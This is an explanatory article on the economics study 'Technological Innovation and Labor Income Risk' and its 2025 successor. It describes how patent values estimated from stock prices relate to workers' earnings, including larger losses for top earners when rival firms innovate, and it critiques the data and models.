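# "Technological Innovation and Labor Income Risk": the Kogan, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Song study of patents and workers' pay

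## How does the study connect a firm's patents to its workers' pay?

*Technological Innovation and Labor Income Risk* (2020) is an economics working paper by Leonid Kogan and Lawrence Schmidt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Dimitris Papanikolaou of Northwestern University and Jae Song of the US Social Security Administration. It examines how labor income risk changes when a worker's employer innovates and when a rival does. Labor income risk is the uncertainty of a worker's future earnings, above all the chance of a large and lasting fall. The authors find that pay tends to rise modestly after the employer's own innovations and to fall after a rival's, with the largest swings among the best-paid workers.

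For most households, the largest part of total wealth is human capital, the value of what a person's skills will earn over the rest of a career. Unlike an investor, who can spread savings over hundreds of companies and sell any of them at short notice, a worker usually has one job, cannot sell a claim on future pay, and can buy almost no insurance against their skills losing value. Models of economic growth include one possible cause of such a loss, creative destruction, in which new products and methods take business from existing firms. Shareholders can diversify much of this risk away. Kogan and colleagues wanted to know how much of it is borne by employees, whose skills may suit only one firm or one generation of technology.

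### Versions of the paper

The earliest known draft, by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2019), dates from March 2019 and already separates a firm's own innovation from its competitors'. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which circulates economics papers before peer review, issued the study in April 2020, and the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College followed in June. The fullest text is the NBER revision of June 2021 (the 2021 version). The 2019 abstract mentions only a simple motivating model, while the 2021 version contains a full model with estimates of what the risk costs workers.

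In December 2025, Kogan, Papanikolaou and Schmidt released a successor, *Winners and Losers*, with Brice Green of MIT and without Song. Green, Kogan and colleagues (2025) state in their first footnote that it subsumes the original study, but it uses different earnings records and a different model. A February draft by Green, Kogan and colleagues (2026) keeps the sample, measures and headline estimates of the December version. The NBER issued the paper as Working Paper 35542 in July 2026, with an almost identical abstract. SSRN, an online paper archive, lists a revision date of 6 March 2026 for the original study, but the entry still has the original title, authors and abstract, so the date probably doesn't indicate new results.

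### From a stock-price move to a patent value

A raw count of patents is a poor gauge of innovation, because most patents are worth little and a few are worth a great deal. The authors therefore weight each patent by an estimate of its dollar value. They take the method from Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, which Kogan and Papanikolaou wrote with Amit Seru and Noah Stoffman. The US patent office publicizes the patents it grants. If a patent will bring its owner monopoly profits, investors who learn of the grant should bid up the owner's shares. The 2017 paper's authors found that trading in a firm's stock picks up after a grant and that returns are more volatile on grant days than on other days, so investors do seem to learn something. The formula is:

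patent value = 1/(1 − π) × 1/N × E[v | r] × M

M is the firm's market capitalization on the day before the grant, and N is the number of patents the firm receives on the grant day. π is the probability that an application succeeds, about 56%. E[v | r] is the filtered return, the part of the stock's return r that the authors attribute to the patent.

Filtering is necessary because a share price moves for many reasons in the few days around a grant, such as a lawsuit or a new product. The authors treat the return as the sum of a patent effect v and unrelated noise. They assume that the patent effect is never negative and follows a bell curve cut off at zero, while the noise follows an ordinary bell curve. As Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation*, set it out, the best estimate of the patent effect is then:

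E[v | r] = δr + √δ · σ · φ(R) / (1 − Φ(R)), where R = −√δ · r / σ

Here σ is the typical size of the noise, φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, and δ is roughly the share of the return's variance that comes from the patent. The authors infer δ from the extra volatility on grant days and hold it constant across firms and years. The noise term varies by firm and year.

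Suppose, for example, that δ is 1/64 and the noise is 1%. If the stock does not move when the patent is granted, the filtered return is 0.100%. If the stock rises by 1%, the filtered return is 0.106%, and if it falls by 1%, 0.094%. For a firm worth $10 billion with one patent that day, a filtered return of 0.1% is $10 million. But investors had already put the probability of a grant at 56%, so the share price already included 56% of the patent's value and the news added only the other 44%. The patent's estimated value is therefore $10 million divided by 0.44, or about $22.7 million. If the firm had received two patents that day, each would be assigned half of this value. The 56% adjustment is the same for every patent, so it does not affect comparisons between firms.

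When the signal is as weak as in this example, a patent's dollar value depends far more on the owner's size and volatility than on which way the stock moved. A 1% rise in the stock price lifts the patent's value from $22.7 million to $24.0 million, while a firm with twice the market capitalization gets twice the value. To address this, the authors divide patent values by firm size and control for size and the volatility of the firm's stock, which they say may affect the measure mechanically. Green and colleagues also try a version that removes whatever a firm's characteristics, industry and year could have predicted, and the average effects on workers' earnings keep their signs.

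The result is a patent's private value, which can differ from its scientific merit. For example, a patent on a minor advance may be very effective at keeping competitors out. However, in the 2017 paper, the researchers found that patents with higher estimated values later attract more citations from other patents. When they repeated their analysis of firm growth with citations instead of dollar values, a firm's own innovation still predicted its growth, but the harm from competitors' innovation disappeared. They take this to mean that stock prices capture private value better than citations do. It also means that findings about competitors depend heavily on the use of stock prices to value patents.

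Arora and colleagues studied the error in these values. They revised their critique in April 2026 and have a journal version in *Organization Science*. Filtering compresses the estimates, so valuable patents come out too low and weak ones too high. Researchers who use the values to compare kinds of patents will understate the gap, because the formula uses one distribution for all patents. The critics found no such bias when researchers use the values to explain another outcome, as the studies of workers' pay do. The resulting estimates are right on average, but their standard errors are too small unless researchers correct them. The critics consider some applications of the method flawed, but not the method itself.

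For the main results on pay, then, the critique affects the precision of the estimates more than their size. It matters more where Kogan and colleagues split a firm's patents into more and less novel ones. Patents that a firm receives on the same day get equal values whatever their novelty, and Arora and colleagues show that the formula is invalid when different kinds arrive together. In their tests, a corrected formula only marginally changed estimates that use patent values as an explanatory variable, so the effect may be small.

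### Own-firm and competitor innovation

The authors use these values to build two yearly measures. Own-firm innovation is the total value of the employer's patents divided by the employer's book assets. Competitor innovation is the total value of patents held by all other public firms in the same industry, divided by those firms' total book assets. Suppose a firm with $5 billion in assets has patents worth $500 million, and its rivals together have $40 billion in assets and patents worth $1.2 billion. Own-firm innovation is then 0.10 and competitor innovation is 0.03. Large competitors affect competitor innovation more than small ones because the ratio pools all rivals. The authors rescale both measures so that one unit is one standard deviation, a typical departure from the average.

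An industry here is a three-digit code in the government's Standard Industrial Classification, a rough guide to which firms compete. Green and colleagues therefore also define rivals by how similar the business descriptions in firms' annual reports are. Average losses from competitor innovation remain under that definition.

The measure of the employer's own patents uses the year of application, and the measure of rivals' patents uses the year of grant. A firm knows what it has invented long before the patent is granted, and it may raise pay at once. If the authors dated the patent by its grant, that raise would fall into the "before" period and hide part of the gain. The dollar value still comes from the stock's move at the grant, so the authors have to assume that the firm already knew roughly what the patent was worth when it applied. For rivals, the grant is the natural date because that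 is when they secure exclusive rights and the market learns that the application succeeded. In both versions, the authors report that most results are qualitatively similar if they date the firm's own patents by grant as well.

### The earnings measure

Earnings come from W-2 forms, on which US employers report each worker's annual pay for tax purposes. They include bonuses, severance pay, restricted stock and the value of exercised stock options, which matter a good deal at the top. The authors compare average pay over the next five years with average pay over the latest three:

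earnings growth = w(t+1 to t+5) − w(t−2 to t)

To calculate each w, the study divides a worker's total pay over the period by the pay that the usual career path predicts at those ages, then takes the logarithm. Without the age adjustment, the usual rise in young workers' pay would look like a gain from innovation.

A worker might earn $100,000 in each of the three base years and the same the next year, then lose her job and earn nothing for a year, and then earn $80,000 in each of the remaining three years. Ignoring age, her five-year average is $68,000, a fall of 32%. If she had instead returned to her old salary after the jobless year, the average would be $80,000, a fall of 20%. Comparing the base period with the jobless year alone would show the same fall in both cases. Averaging gives lasting changes more weight than temporary ones and leaves fewer observations with no income.

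A worker enters the data in a year when she works for a public firm that the authors can match to its patents. The study then counts her later pay from any employer, including private companies. This is essential for a study of risk because the largest losses often follow a lost job, when the original firm's payroll records would end. However, the 2021 version leaves out people with more than minor self-employment income in any year used in the calculation, so it may miss a manager who loses a job and becomes an independent consultant.

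### The samples

The two versions differ in whom they follow.

| | 2021 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings records | 10% random sample of US men, from Social Security files | Respondents to the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey, linked to Social Security files |
| Years | 1980–2013 | 1980–2020 |
| Size | 14.6 million matched worker-years | 5.6 million person-years, from 780,000 people at 9,700 firms |
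| Top earners | Top 5% within their firm | Top 5% within their industry |

The appendix of the 2021 version gives a lower figure for the baseline estimation, 11.4 million worker-years. Kogan and colleagues link workers to firms through the tax number that appears on both the W-2 and the front of a company's annual report. Large companies often pay staff through several tax numbers, so the researchers also searched benefit-plan filings to identify subsidiaries, which raised the estimation sample from 7.8 million to 11.4 million worker-years. After excluding financial firms and utilities, they found earnings records for about 84% of the public firm-years they looked for.

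Green and colleagues began with 61.6 million matched worker-years and dropped most of them by limiting the sample to ages 25–55 and requiring enough earnings history and company data. They don't mention limiting it to men. The two versions differ in the years covered, the people included and the ranking of top earners, so a difference between their results has no single obvious cause.

In both versions, the authors weight workers so that every firm counts equally in a given year, however many of its employees are in the sample. The average effects therefore describe workers at a typical public firm more than the typical employee across all public firms.

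### Invention and adoption

A patent has a stock-market value only if its owner's stock is publicly traded. "Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth" (2017) matched 31% of the US patents granted since 1926 to public firms. The measure therefore omits inventions by private start-ups and universities, even those that take business from a worker's employer. It also omits any innovation that a firm does not patent.

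The measures also track which firms invent a technology, not which firms use it. When a carmaker installs robots that a machinery company has patented, the patents count toward the machinery company's innovation and not the carmaker's, although the carmaker's welders may lose work. Kogan and colleagues state that they do not measure the adoption of technologies developed by other firms. They consider this a likely reason why their findings seem to conflict with the traditional view that new technology favors highly skilled workers.

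## What happens to pay when a worker's own firm or a rival innovates?

Kogan and colleagues first look at whole industries, before separating a firm's patents from its rivals'. They group workers by industry, age and past earnings, and measure how much earnings growth varies within each group over the next five years. When an industry's innovation is one standard deviation higher, the variance of earnings growth is about 10% higher for the top 5% of earners and about 5% higher for workers between the 75th and 95th percentiles (0.095 and 0.05 in logarithms). They find no significant rise for workers below the 75th percentile. The variance of profit growth across firms also rises, by about 8%.

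Innovation in an industry is therefore associated with a wider spread of pay outcomes among its best-paid workers. But the spread doesn't show who gains and who loses, so the rest of the study follows individual workers and separates innovation by their employer from innovation by its rivals.

### Average effects

The authors estimate an equation of this form:

earnings growth = a × own-firm innovation + b × competitor innovation + controls + error

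The controls include the worker's age, past earnings and recent earnings growth, as well as the firm's size, stock volatility and industry. In effect, a and b come from comparing workers with similar ages and pay records at similar firms, where the firms or their rivals innovated by different amounts. A second equation replaces workers' earnings with the firm's gross profits (revenue minus the cost of goods sold).

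The table shows what follows one standard deviation more innovation. That is a large amount, equal across the firms in the 2021 version to patents worth 24% of the firm's book assets or, for innovation by rivals, 27% of the rivals' combined assets. Fewer than one firm in ten reaches 24% in a typical year, and more than half have almost no patent value.

| Effect over five years | Own firm innovates, 2021 version | Own firm innovates, 2025 version | Rivals innovate, 2021 version | Rivals innovate, 2025 version |
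|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's profits | +8.0% | +5.7% | −4.9% | −4.1% |
| Workers' earnings, average | +1.4% | +0.8% | −1.9% | −1.2% |
| Pass-through, average | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Top earners' earnings | +1.5% | +2.6% | −5.9% | −3.9% |
| Top earners' pass-through | 0.19 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 0.95 |

Pass-through is the percentage change in workers' earnings divided by the percentage change in their firm's profits after the same event. In the 2021 version, own-firm innovation raises earnings by 1.38% and profits by 7.99%, a pass-through of 0.17. Competitor innovation lowers earnings by 1.88% and profits by 4.93%, a pass-through of 0.38. For someone earning $100,000, each 1% rise in profits from the firm's own patents goes with about $170 more pay a year, and each 1% fall from rivals' patents goes with about $380 less.

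In their conclusion, Green and colleagues write that earnings losses from competitor innovation are more than twice as large as the fall in profits. This contradicts their own estimates, in which profits fall by 4.1% and average earnings by 1.2%. The pass-through from profits to earnings is twice as large, at 0.29 against 0.14. Even top earners' pay falls by a slightly smaller percentage than their firms' profits.

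The own-firm figure is in line with three earlier studies that Kogan and colleagues cite. Van Reenen (1996), in *The Creation and Capture of Rents*, found a pass-through of 0.29 at British companies. Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2019), in *Who Profits from Patents?*, found 0.19 to 0.23 at American companies. Lamadon, Mogstad and Setzler (2022), in a paper on rent sharing, found 0.13 to 0.14 in US tax data. The figure for competitor innovation has no comparable estimate because earlier studies of innovation and pay looked only at the worker's own firm.

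The gap between the two pass-throughs is less certain than the average effects themselves, because each pass-through is a ratio of two estimates that both contain error. If those errors are independent, the standard errors that Green and colleagues report imply a standard error of roughly 0.04 for the 0.14 and 0.13 for the 0.29, so the gap is only about one standard error wide. The same calculation for the 2021 version gives a gap of more than two standard errors. However, Kogan and colleagues' earnings estimates allow for correlated errors only within a firm. Since all firms in an industry face nearly the same competitor innovation, the standard errors on those estimates are probably too small.

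The gap also depends on how rivals are defined. When Green and colleagues identify rivals by their business descriptions instead of industry codes, workers' earnings rise by 0.86% after their own firm innovates and fall by 1.01% after a competitor does. Combined with the matching profit estimates, these changes give pass-throughs of 0.16 and 0.22, respectively. Workers still lose proportionally more than they gain, but the difference is much smaller than with industry codes.

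Workers' earnings don't seem to recover after a competitor innovates. In the 2025 version, competitor innovation lowers average earnings by 1.1% over three years and by 1.2% over ten. The gain from own-firm innovation shrinks from 0.9% over three years to 0.6% over ten. In the 2021 version, the ten-year loss from competitor innovation is 2.3%, larger than the five-year loss.

Much of this would not appear in a firm's accounts. Green and colleagues find that after competitor innovation, a firm's total payroll falls by 3.4% and its employment by 2.8%, while its pay per worker falls by a statistically insignificant 0.6%. The firm's average pay excludes the losses of workers who leave. Total payroll also responds almost symmetrically to gains and losses in profits, changing by a little over 0.8% for each 1% change in either direction. The asymmetry appears only in data that follow individual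 workers.

### How evenly workers share the gains and losses

An average loss of 1.2% could mean that every worker loses 1.2%, or that one worker in 40 loses half their pay and the rest lose nothing. To tell such cases apart, the study uses quantile regression, which estimates how a chosen percentile of the outcome changes with innovation, whereas an ordinary regression estimates how the average changes. Among 100 similar workers ranked from worst to best earnings growth, the 5th percentile is the earnings growth of the worker fifth from the bottom. The regression estimates how much lower that figure is when rivals innovate more, though the worker in fifth place may not be the same person.

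If researchers estimate each percentile separately, they can get impossible results, such as a 10th percentile below the 5th. The authors avoid this with a method that Schmidt developed with Y. Zhu. They estimate the median directly and every other percentile by its distance from its neighbor:

median = x · β₀

25th percentile = median − exp(x · β₁)

10th percentile = 25th percentile − exp(x · β₂)

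Here x stands for the innovation measures and controls. An exponential is always positive, so the percentiles stay in order. If the coefficient on competitor innovation in β₂ is positive, more innovation by competitors widens the gap between the 25th and 10th percentiles and lengthens the left tail, the worst part of the distribution.

The results are in log points, or hundredths of a natural logarithm. One log point is about 1%, but the two measures differ more for large changes, so a fall of 82 log points is a fall of 56%.

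In the 2021 version, competitor innovation lowers median earnings growth by 1.1 log points, the 10th percentile by 3.3 and the 5th percentile by 4.2, so a few workers lose much more than most. Own-firm innovation raises the median by 0.9 log points, the 5th percentile by less than half a point, and the 75th and 95th percentiles by 2 to 3. The pattern is the same in the 2025 version, but the effects are smaller. Competitor innovation lowers the 5th percentile by 2.2 log points and the median by 0.8, and own-firm innovation raises the 95th percentile by 1.3 and the median by 0.5.

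In the 2021 version of the paper, top earners' 5th percentile falls by 14 log points after competitors innovate, compared with 1.1 to 2.7 points for the bottom three quarters of workers. Kogan and colleagues note that the drop for top earners is comparable to the change in high earners' left tail during a recession. In the 2025 version, top earners' 5th percentile falls by 7.1 points and their median by 2.

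These shifts add to losses that are already severe. In the 2025 sample, the 5th percentile of top earners' five-year earnings growth is −82 log points. Ignoring the age adjustment, a worker at that percentile who had earned $200,000 a year would average about $88,000 a year over the next five years. If competitors' innovation were one standard deviation higher, that average would fall to about $82,000.

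Whether a wider spread of outcomes means more risk depends on what workers know in advance. In conference slides on the study, Kogan and colleagues define risk as differences in outcomes among workers who look alike in the data. But a manager may know that her division is about to become obsolete, so she expects a loss that the researchers could not have predicted. They therefore present greater risk as their preferred interpretation and acknowledge that the results alone do not establish it.

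### How robust is the result for top earners?

In both versions, top earners lose the most on average when a competitor innovates. The versions differ more on who gains when a worker's own firm innovates. In the 2021 version, every group gains between 1.1% and 1.9%. In the 2025 version, top earners gain 2.6%, while gains in the bottom half are below 0.5% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

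Top earners lose much more from competitors' innovation in some industries than in others. Kogan and colleagues split industries at the median rate of innovation. In the more innovative half, competitor innovation lowers top earners' pay by 4.3% and firms' profits by 4.6%. In the less innovative half, it lowers them by 0.4% and 0.2%. The researchers don't say whether they measure a standard deviation of innovation separately in each half. If they do, it represents a smaller increase in the less innovative industries, which accounts for part of the difference. Top earners' losses are also concentrated in industries with high average wages (4.8% against 0.6%) and in those with wide pay differences (4.4% against 0.1%).

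The way workers are ranked poses a harder problem for the claim. The 2025 version ranks them by pay within their industry, so a person can be a top earner because of an unusually senior job or because the whole firm pays well. In an appendix table, Green and colleagues adjust each worker's pay for the firm's average before ranking. Top earners' loss from competitor innovation then shrinks from 3.9% to 2.2%, while the bottom quarter's loss grows from 1.1% to 1.8%. The difference of 0.4 percentage points is less than half the standard error of the top group's estimate, so the data don't show that top earners lose more on average. Top earners still gain more from their own firm's innovation after the adjustment, at 2.2% against 0.7%.

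This suggests that much of the extra loss in the 2025 version comes from working at a high-paying firm. That is hard to reconcile with the 2021 version, which ranks workers against colleagues at the same firm and still finds a loss of 5.9% at the top and 1.9% at the bottom. The two versions use different samples and control variables, and Green and colleagues do not discuss the 2021 result. Their check covers only average losses, so top earners could still face a higher risk of very large losses than colleagues who earn less.

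Age alone can't explain why top earners are the most exposed. High earners tend to be older, and older workers may find it harder to adapt to new methods. But when Kogan and colleagues repeated the analysis for workers aged 25–34, 35–44 and 45–58, top earners were still the most exposed within each group, although younger workers fared somewhat better overall.

Stock options could also distort the results. W-2 forms record most options when an employee exercises them, not when the firm grants them, so two managers with identical options could appear to have very different earnings growth because one exercised them earlier. If this explained the wider spread, a rise in the firm's share price should also stretch the left tail. Kogan and colleagues instead find that after a good year for the stock, top earners' outcomes improve across the whole distribution. Option timing is therefore unlikely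 to be the main cause, though it may still add some noise.

Some options never appear on a W-2 because the law exempts a limited amount of "incentive stock options" from tax at exercise. Nearly all of these go to the top tenth of earners, so Green and colleagues repeated their analysis with income from individual tax returns. After competitors innovate, top earners lose 4.3% of adjusted gross income, a broad measure that includes investment income, and 3.8% of wages and salaries alone. Missing option income therefore doesn't seem to create the losses. But continuous tax-return data begin only around 2000, and a married couple's joint return includes the spouse's income, which makes it a less exact measure of one worker's pay.

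### Is innovation the cause?

Kogan and colleagues caution that the links they find need not be causal. For example, firms that do a lot of research may simply pay people differently. Green and colleagues are more confident and think that, given their controls, it is reasonable to treat the arrival of patents as an outside shock. Neither version has an experiment that could settle whether the links are causal. Some researchers rely on the chance assignment of patent applications to more or less lenient examiners, but that doesn't work here because many of these firms file hundreds of applications a year, so the differences between examiners average out.

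The estimated effects of innovation could instead reflect research spending. In the 2021 version, the estimates hardly change when the authors compare firms that spend the same share of their assets on research and development, and the 2025 version includes this control throughout. This makes it less likely that own-firm effects merely reflect the kind of company that invests in research, though the control can't rule out differences in how well firms manage their research. It also helps little in interpreting the effects of competitor innovation, because it measures only the employer's spending.

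The results also don't seem to arise because innovative firms were already doing well and their rivals already declining. In both versions, innovation is unrelated to the firm's profits over the previous five years, and Green and colleagues find the same for payroll, employment and pay per worker. They also find that workers' earnings growth over five years doesn't predict innovation by their firm or its rivals six to ten years after the starting date. Such a link should appear if innovative firms always attracted people on steeper career paths. These tests make lasting differences between firms an unlikely explanation, but they can't rule out an event that arrives at the same time as the patents, such as a shift in demand that both encourages rivals to patent and hurts the worker's firm.

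To address that possibility, the authors replaced innovation with other measures of rivals' success. After accounting for the profits of the worker's own firm, they find no meaningful link between rivals' profits and the worker's pay. Higher stock returns for rivals are, if anything, associated with slightly higher pay. Workers therefore don't lose out whenever rivals prosper, which suggests that the harm is specific to innovation. But the test has two weaknesses. An industry boom raises both rivals' profits and the worker's pay, which could mask the harm from rivals that take customers away. And if rivals hurt workers by reducing their employer's profits, as the authors believe, then holding those profits constant removes the effect the test is meant to detect.

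Finally, Kogan and colleagues argue that the stock market's reaction to a patent should be a surprise, so no earlier trend can explain it. They acknowledge that this argument applies only to how valuable a firm's patents are, not to whether it patents at all. Even the value is partly predictable from the firm's size and volatility. When Green and colleagues remove the predictable part of own-firm innovation, workers' average gain falls from 0.8% to 0.6% but remains statistically significant. They don't make the same adjustment to competitor innovation, which has the larger effect.

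## Why are the losses larger than the gains, and why do high earners lose most?

In both versions of the study, losses exceed gains mainly because of job loss. A firm that gets ahead shares part of its gains with future hires, while a firm that falls behind may lay off current workers. Losing a job costs high earners so much because their skills suit only one technology, according to the 2021 version, or because they were unusually well matched to their jobs, according to the 2025 version. The versions also differ on whether a firm's own innovation puts its best-paid workers at risk.

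### The 2021 model: skills that go out of date

In the model by Kogan and colleagues, a firm is a collection of product lines, and each line needs one manager. The manager could divert output for her own benefit, but would keep only a fraction b of whatever she took. The firm therefore pays her the same fraction b of the line's profit, which removes the temptation. Her pay is:

w = b(1 − 1/(kz))X

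Here X is output, k is the firm's technology lead over its closest rival, and z measures how well the manager's skills fit the technology. A newly hired manager has a z of 1. The part in parentheses is profit as a share of output.

Suppose z is 1 and a rival narrows the lead from 1.25 to 1.10. The profit share falls from 0.20 to 0.09, so the line's profit and the manager's pay both fall by 55%. The leads in the fitted model are much smaller, at most about 5%, but pay follows profit in the same way.

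A rival can also overtake the firm. It then takes the product line and hires its own manager, and the old manager becomes unemployed. In the fitted model she finds work after about four months on average, but she starts the new job with a z of 1, so she loses any extra pay she earned from a better fit.

Innovation by her own firm raises k and therefore profits. But her skills may not suit the new method, so the model also redraws z:

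log z (new) = 0.013 + 0.413 × log z (old) + a random shock

On average, only about 41% of a manager's advantage over a typical manager carries over to the new technology. If her z falls below 1, a new hire would do the job better, and the firm replaces her. The firm's owners benefit whoever runs the new technology, but she benefits only if she can still do the job well. But when a rival gets ahead, she bears her full share of the loss.

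The model reproduces top earners' pay patterns fairly well, but this fit is weak evidence for the model because the authors chose its 10 parameters to match those patterns. The model also doesn't explain why managers lose more than other workers, because that difference follows from its assumptions that other workers never lose their jobs and receive no share of profits. It does predict that better-paid managers face larger losses than other managers, because they have more to lose.

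### The 2025 model: losing an unusually good job

Green and colleagues include all workers. Each worker has five possible jobs, is more productive in some than in others, and takes the one that pays best. Because few other jobs suit her as well, her employer can pay her less than her work is worth to the firm. The firm also has to raise wages to expand, so pay rises and falls with its success.

Firms in this model innovate in two ways. They can improve a product they already make, which raises pay for the people who work on it and gradually lowers pay at rivals. These gains and losses are roughly equal in size. Firms can also take over a rival's product, which makes losses larger than gains overall. The winning firm hires people to make its new product, so much of its payroll growth goes to newcomers and its existing employees gain little. At the losing firm, everyone who worked on the product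 loses their job.

A displaced worker gets one new random offer to replace the job she lost, then picks the best of her five options. Because she was already in her best job, she usually ends up with lower pay. The size of the loss depends on the gap between her best and second-best jobs.

An engineer might earn $200,000 and be able to earn $110,000 in her second-best job, while a clerk earns $50,000 and could earn $47,000 in hers. If both lose their jobs and get no offer better than the second-best job, the engineer's pay falls by 45% and the clerk's by 6%. The clerk is also more likely to get an offer that beats her old job, because that job was an ordinary match for her.

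High earners in the model tend to resemble the engineer, since they often earn so much because of one exceptionally good match. Managers, who make up 30% of the model's workforce, also differ more than laborers in how well they suit different jobs. Pass-through for the 5% of workers with the largest gaps is more than twice that of other groups.

The model explains top earners better than it explains everyone else. The table compares its pass-through with the estimates from the data.

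| | Own firm innovates, model | Own firm innovates, data | Rivals innovate, model | Rivals innovate, data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Bottom quarter | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Top earners | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Green and colleagues write that the model matches these figures. But the average gap between losses and gains is 0.04 in the model and 0.15 in the data, even though they chose the model's parameters partly to fit these numbers. The model also predicts no loss for the bottom quarter when rivals innovate, whereas in the data these workers lose about as much per 1% of profit as the average worker. So losing a good match can't be the whole explanation. Time spent looking for work may explain the rest, but the model leaves it out by assuming that displaced workers move straight to their next-best option.

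### Evidence from lost jobs

If job loss causes most of the damage, workers who leave their firm should fare worse than those who stay. Kogan and colleagues compare "movers", who are no longer with their employer three years later, with "stayers", who are. After rivals innovate, the left tail of top earners' pay growth worsens in both groups, but considerably more among movers. After their own firm innovates, it worsens only among movers.

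This comparison has a weakness, because innovation may also change which workers leave. Other employers may assume that anyone a successful firm lets go was a weak performer, a form of adverse selection. Movers might then struggle because of this stigma rather than outdated skills.

Kogan and colleagues reply that if stigma caused the losses, workers who leave after any good news for the firm should do badly, but they find no such pattern among workers who left after high stock returns. They accept that stigma could still matter if innovation differs from other good news, for example because it reveals which employees lack a newly important skill. This would fit their model, in which new technology makes some skills less useful. So their evidence makes a general stigma unlikely, but it can't separate the effect of having outdated skills from the effect of a layoff signaling that a worker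 has them.

The 2021 version also counts the years in which a worker has no W-2 earnings. A one-standard-deviation increase in rivals' innovation adds 0.022 such years over five years for top earners, or one extra year for every 46 people. The same increase in innovation by their own firm adds 0.011. The average is 0.142 years, so the increase after rivals innovate is about 15% of the average. The measure leaves out spells without work that don't cover a full calendar year.

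These long absences account for much of the left tail. When workers with a year of no earnings are excluded, own-firm innovation no longer worsens top earners' worst outcomes, and the harm from rivals' innovation is significantly smaller but remains.

Some people with no earnings may have chosen to take time off, so the authors also look at applications for Social Security disability insurance. People can apply only on medical grounds, but economists have found that applications also rise when job prospects worsen. Among top earners, the share who apply within five years rises by 0.19 percentage points after rivals innovate and by 0.08 points after their own firm does. About 2.6% of all workers apply within five years.

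Workers in the bottom quarter, by contrast, have slightly fewer years without earnings after rivals innovate, and their disability applications fall by 0.35 points. Kogan and colleagues don't explain these declines, but the declines suggest that the bottom quarter's average loss of 1.9% in the 2021 version does not come from long-term joblessness.

Green and colleagues use a different measure, involuntary exit. Because their records don't show why a worker left, they count an exit as involuntary if the worker leaves the firm within five years and her earnings growth is in the bottom 20% of the sample. A one-standard-deviation increase in innovation by rivals raises the probability of such an exit by 0.81 percentage points on average, by 0.70 points for the bottom quarter and by 1.87 points for top earners.

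The definition will misclassify some people. For example, someone who quits to care for a parent counts as an involuntary exit, while someone who is laid off and soon finds an equally good job doesn't. Because poor earnings growth is part of the definition, this result partly repeats the finding that rivals' innovation worsens the left tail. The result also shows that many of the large losses occur among people who change employers or stop working. The 2025 model predicts a similar pattern across pay groups, though with smaller effects, and the authors did not fit the model to these numbers.

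### Which innovations do the most harm?

The 2021 model implies that a firm's own innovation threatens its managers only if the innovation changes how they work. Kogan and colleagues cite Thomas Davenport's 1993 book on process innovation, which describes a manufacturing group at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. In 1985, the group began a five-year plan to introduce computer-aided design and computer-integrated manufacturing, and its manager replaced people who resisted or adapted too slowly.

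To test the idea, Kogan, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Song divide patents by novelty and by whether they cover processes or products. They score how similar two patents' texts are, giving more weight to rarer words, and call a patent novel if it scores no higher than 0.5 against every patent the firm filed in the previous five years. About 35% of patents qualify. They separate process patents from product patents by the share of a patent's legal claims that begin with phrases such as "A method for".

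The results support the model. Only novel patents worsen the left tail of top earners' earnings growth. Process patents lower the 5th percentile of that growth by 4.5 percentage points, while other patents mostly raise pay across the whole distribution. The harm from process patents is greatest for top earners who had been with the firm for at least three years, especially those who then left. These people had the most time to build skills specific to the firm.

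Green and colleagues apply the same novelty test but call the patents that pass it radical and the rest incremental. They expect radical patents to help a firm take business from rivals, which would benefit new hires more than existing staff.

| Effect over five years | Radical patents | Incremental patents |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's profits | +9.3% | +3.9% |
| Firm's employment | +5.6% | +1.2% |
| Workers' earnings, average | +1.1% | +0.7% |
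| Top earners' earnings | +2.3% | +2.8% |
| Pass-through, average | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Top earners' pass-through | 0.25 | 0.73 |

(The text of the 2025 version lists the pass-through figures in the reverse order. Dividing the earnings effects by the profit effects confirms the order shown here.)

Radical patents raise profits and employment much more than incremental ones, yet top earners gain no more from them. Top earners' pay differs by half a percentage point between the two types, which is well within the margin of error, so the data don't show that radical patents are worse for them. Pass-through to their pay is lower for radical patents mostly because profits rise more.

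So the two versions use the same division of patents to support different explanations. Novel patents might make managers' skills obsolete, or they might lead the firm to make new products and have new people work on them. The novelty score can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it measures only how much a patent differs from the firm's earlier ones. The split between processes and products is better evidence that skills become obsolete, but Green and colleagues don't repeat it.

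### Does a firm's own innovation endanger its top earners?

In both the 2021 and 2025 versions, top earners are more likely to suffer large losses when rivals innovate. The results for innovation by the employer differ. In the 2021 version, it raises top earners' average pay but lowers the 5th and 10th percentiles of their earnings growth, which Kogan and colleagues call a "mixed blessing". In the 2025 version, it lowers the probability that a top earner leaves involuntarily by 0.79 percentage points, the largest reduction for any pay group.

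Green and colleagues report that own-firm innovation raises top earners' 95th percentile by 3.5 points and their median by 1.8. They don't give the effect on the 5th percentile in the text. The earlier version described a wider left tail, but this one doesn't, and they don't discuss the change. Their model also has no such downside risk, because in it an improvement to the product a worker makes can only help her.

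The results may conflict partly because they use different outcomes. A worker whose earnings fall by somewhat more than 16% is in the bottom 20% of the 2025 sample, whereas the 5th percentile for top earners is a fall of 56%. Both results could be right if an employer's innovation makes moderate losses rarer but the few severe losses worse.

The ranking of workers may matter more. The 2021 version ranks workers within each firm, so its top earners are the firm's most senior people, whose work may depend heavily on its own methods. The 2025 version ranks workers within industries, so its top earners also include specialists at firms that pay everyone well. Kogan and colleagues tried the industry ranking as a check and describe their main results as very similar. But judging by the scales of their charts, the decline in top earners' worst outcomes after their own firm innovates is much smaller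 with that ranking, perhaps half a log point instead of about two.

The difference in samples could also contribute. The 2021 version includes men up to age 58, while the 2025 version stops at 55. A few of the older men may have retired within the five years, which would look like a severe loss of earnings. The 2025 version's control for research spending is unlikely to be a reason, because adding it barely changed the 2021 estimates.

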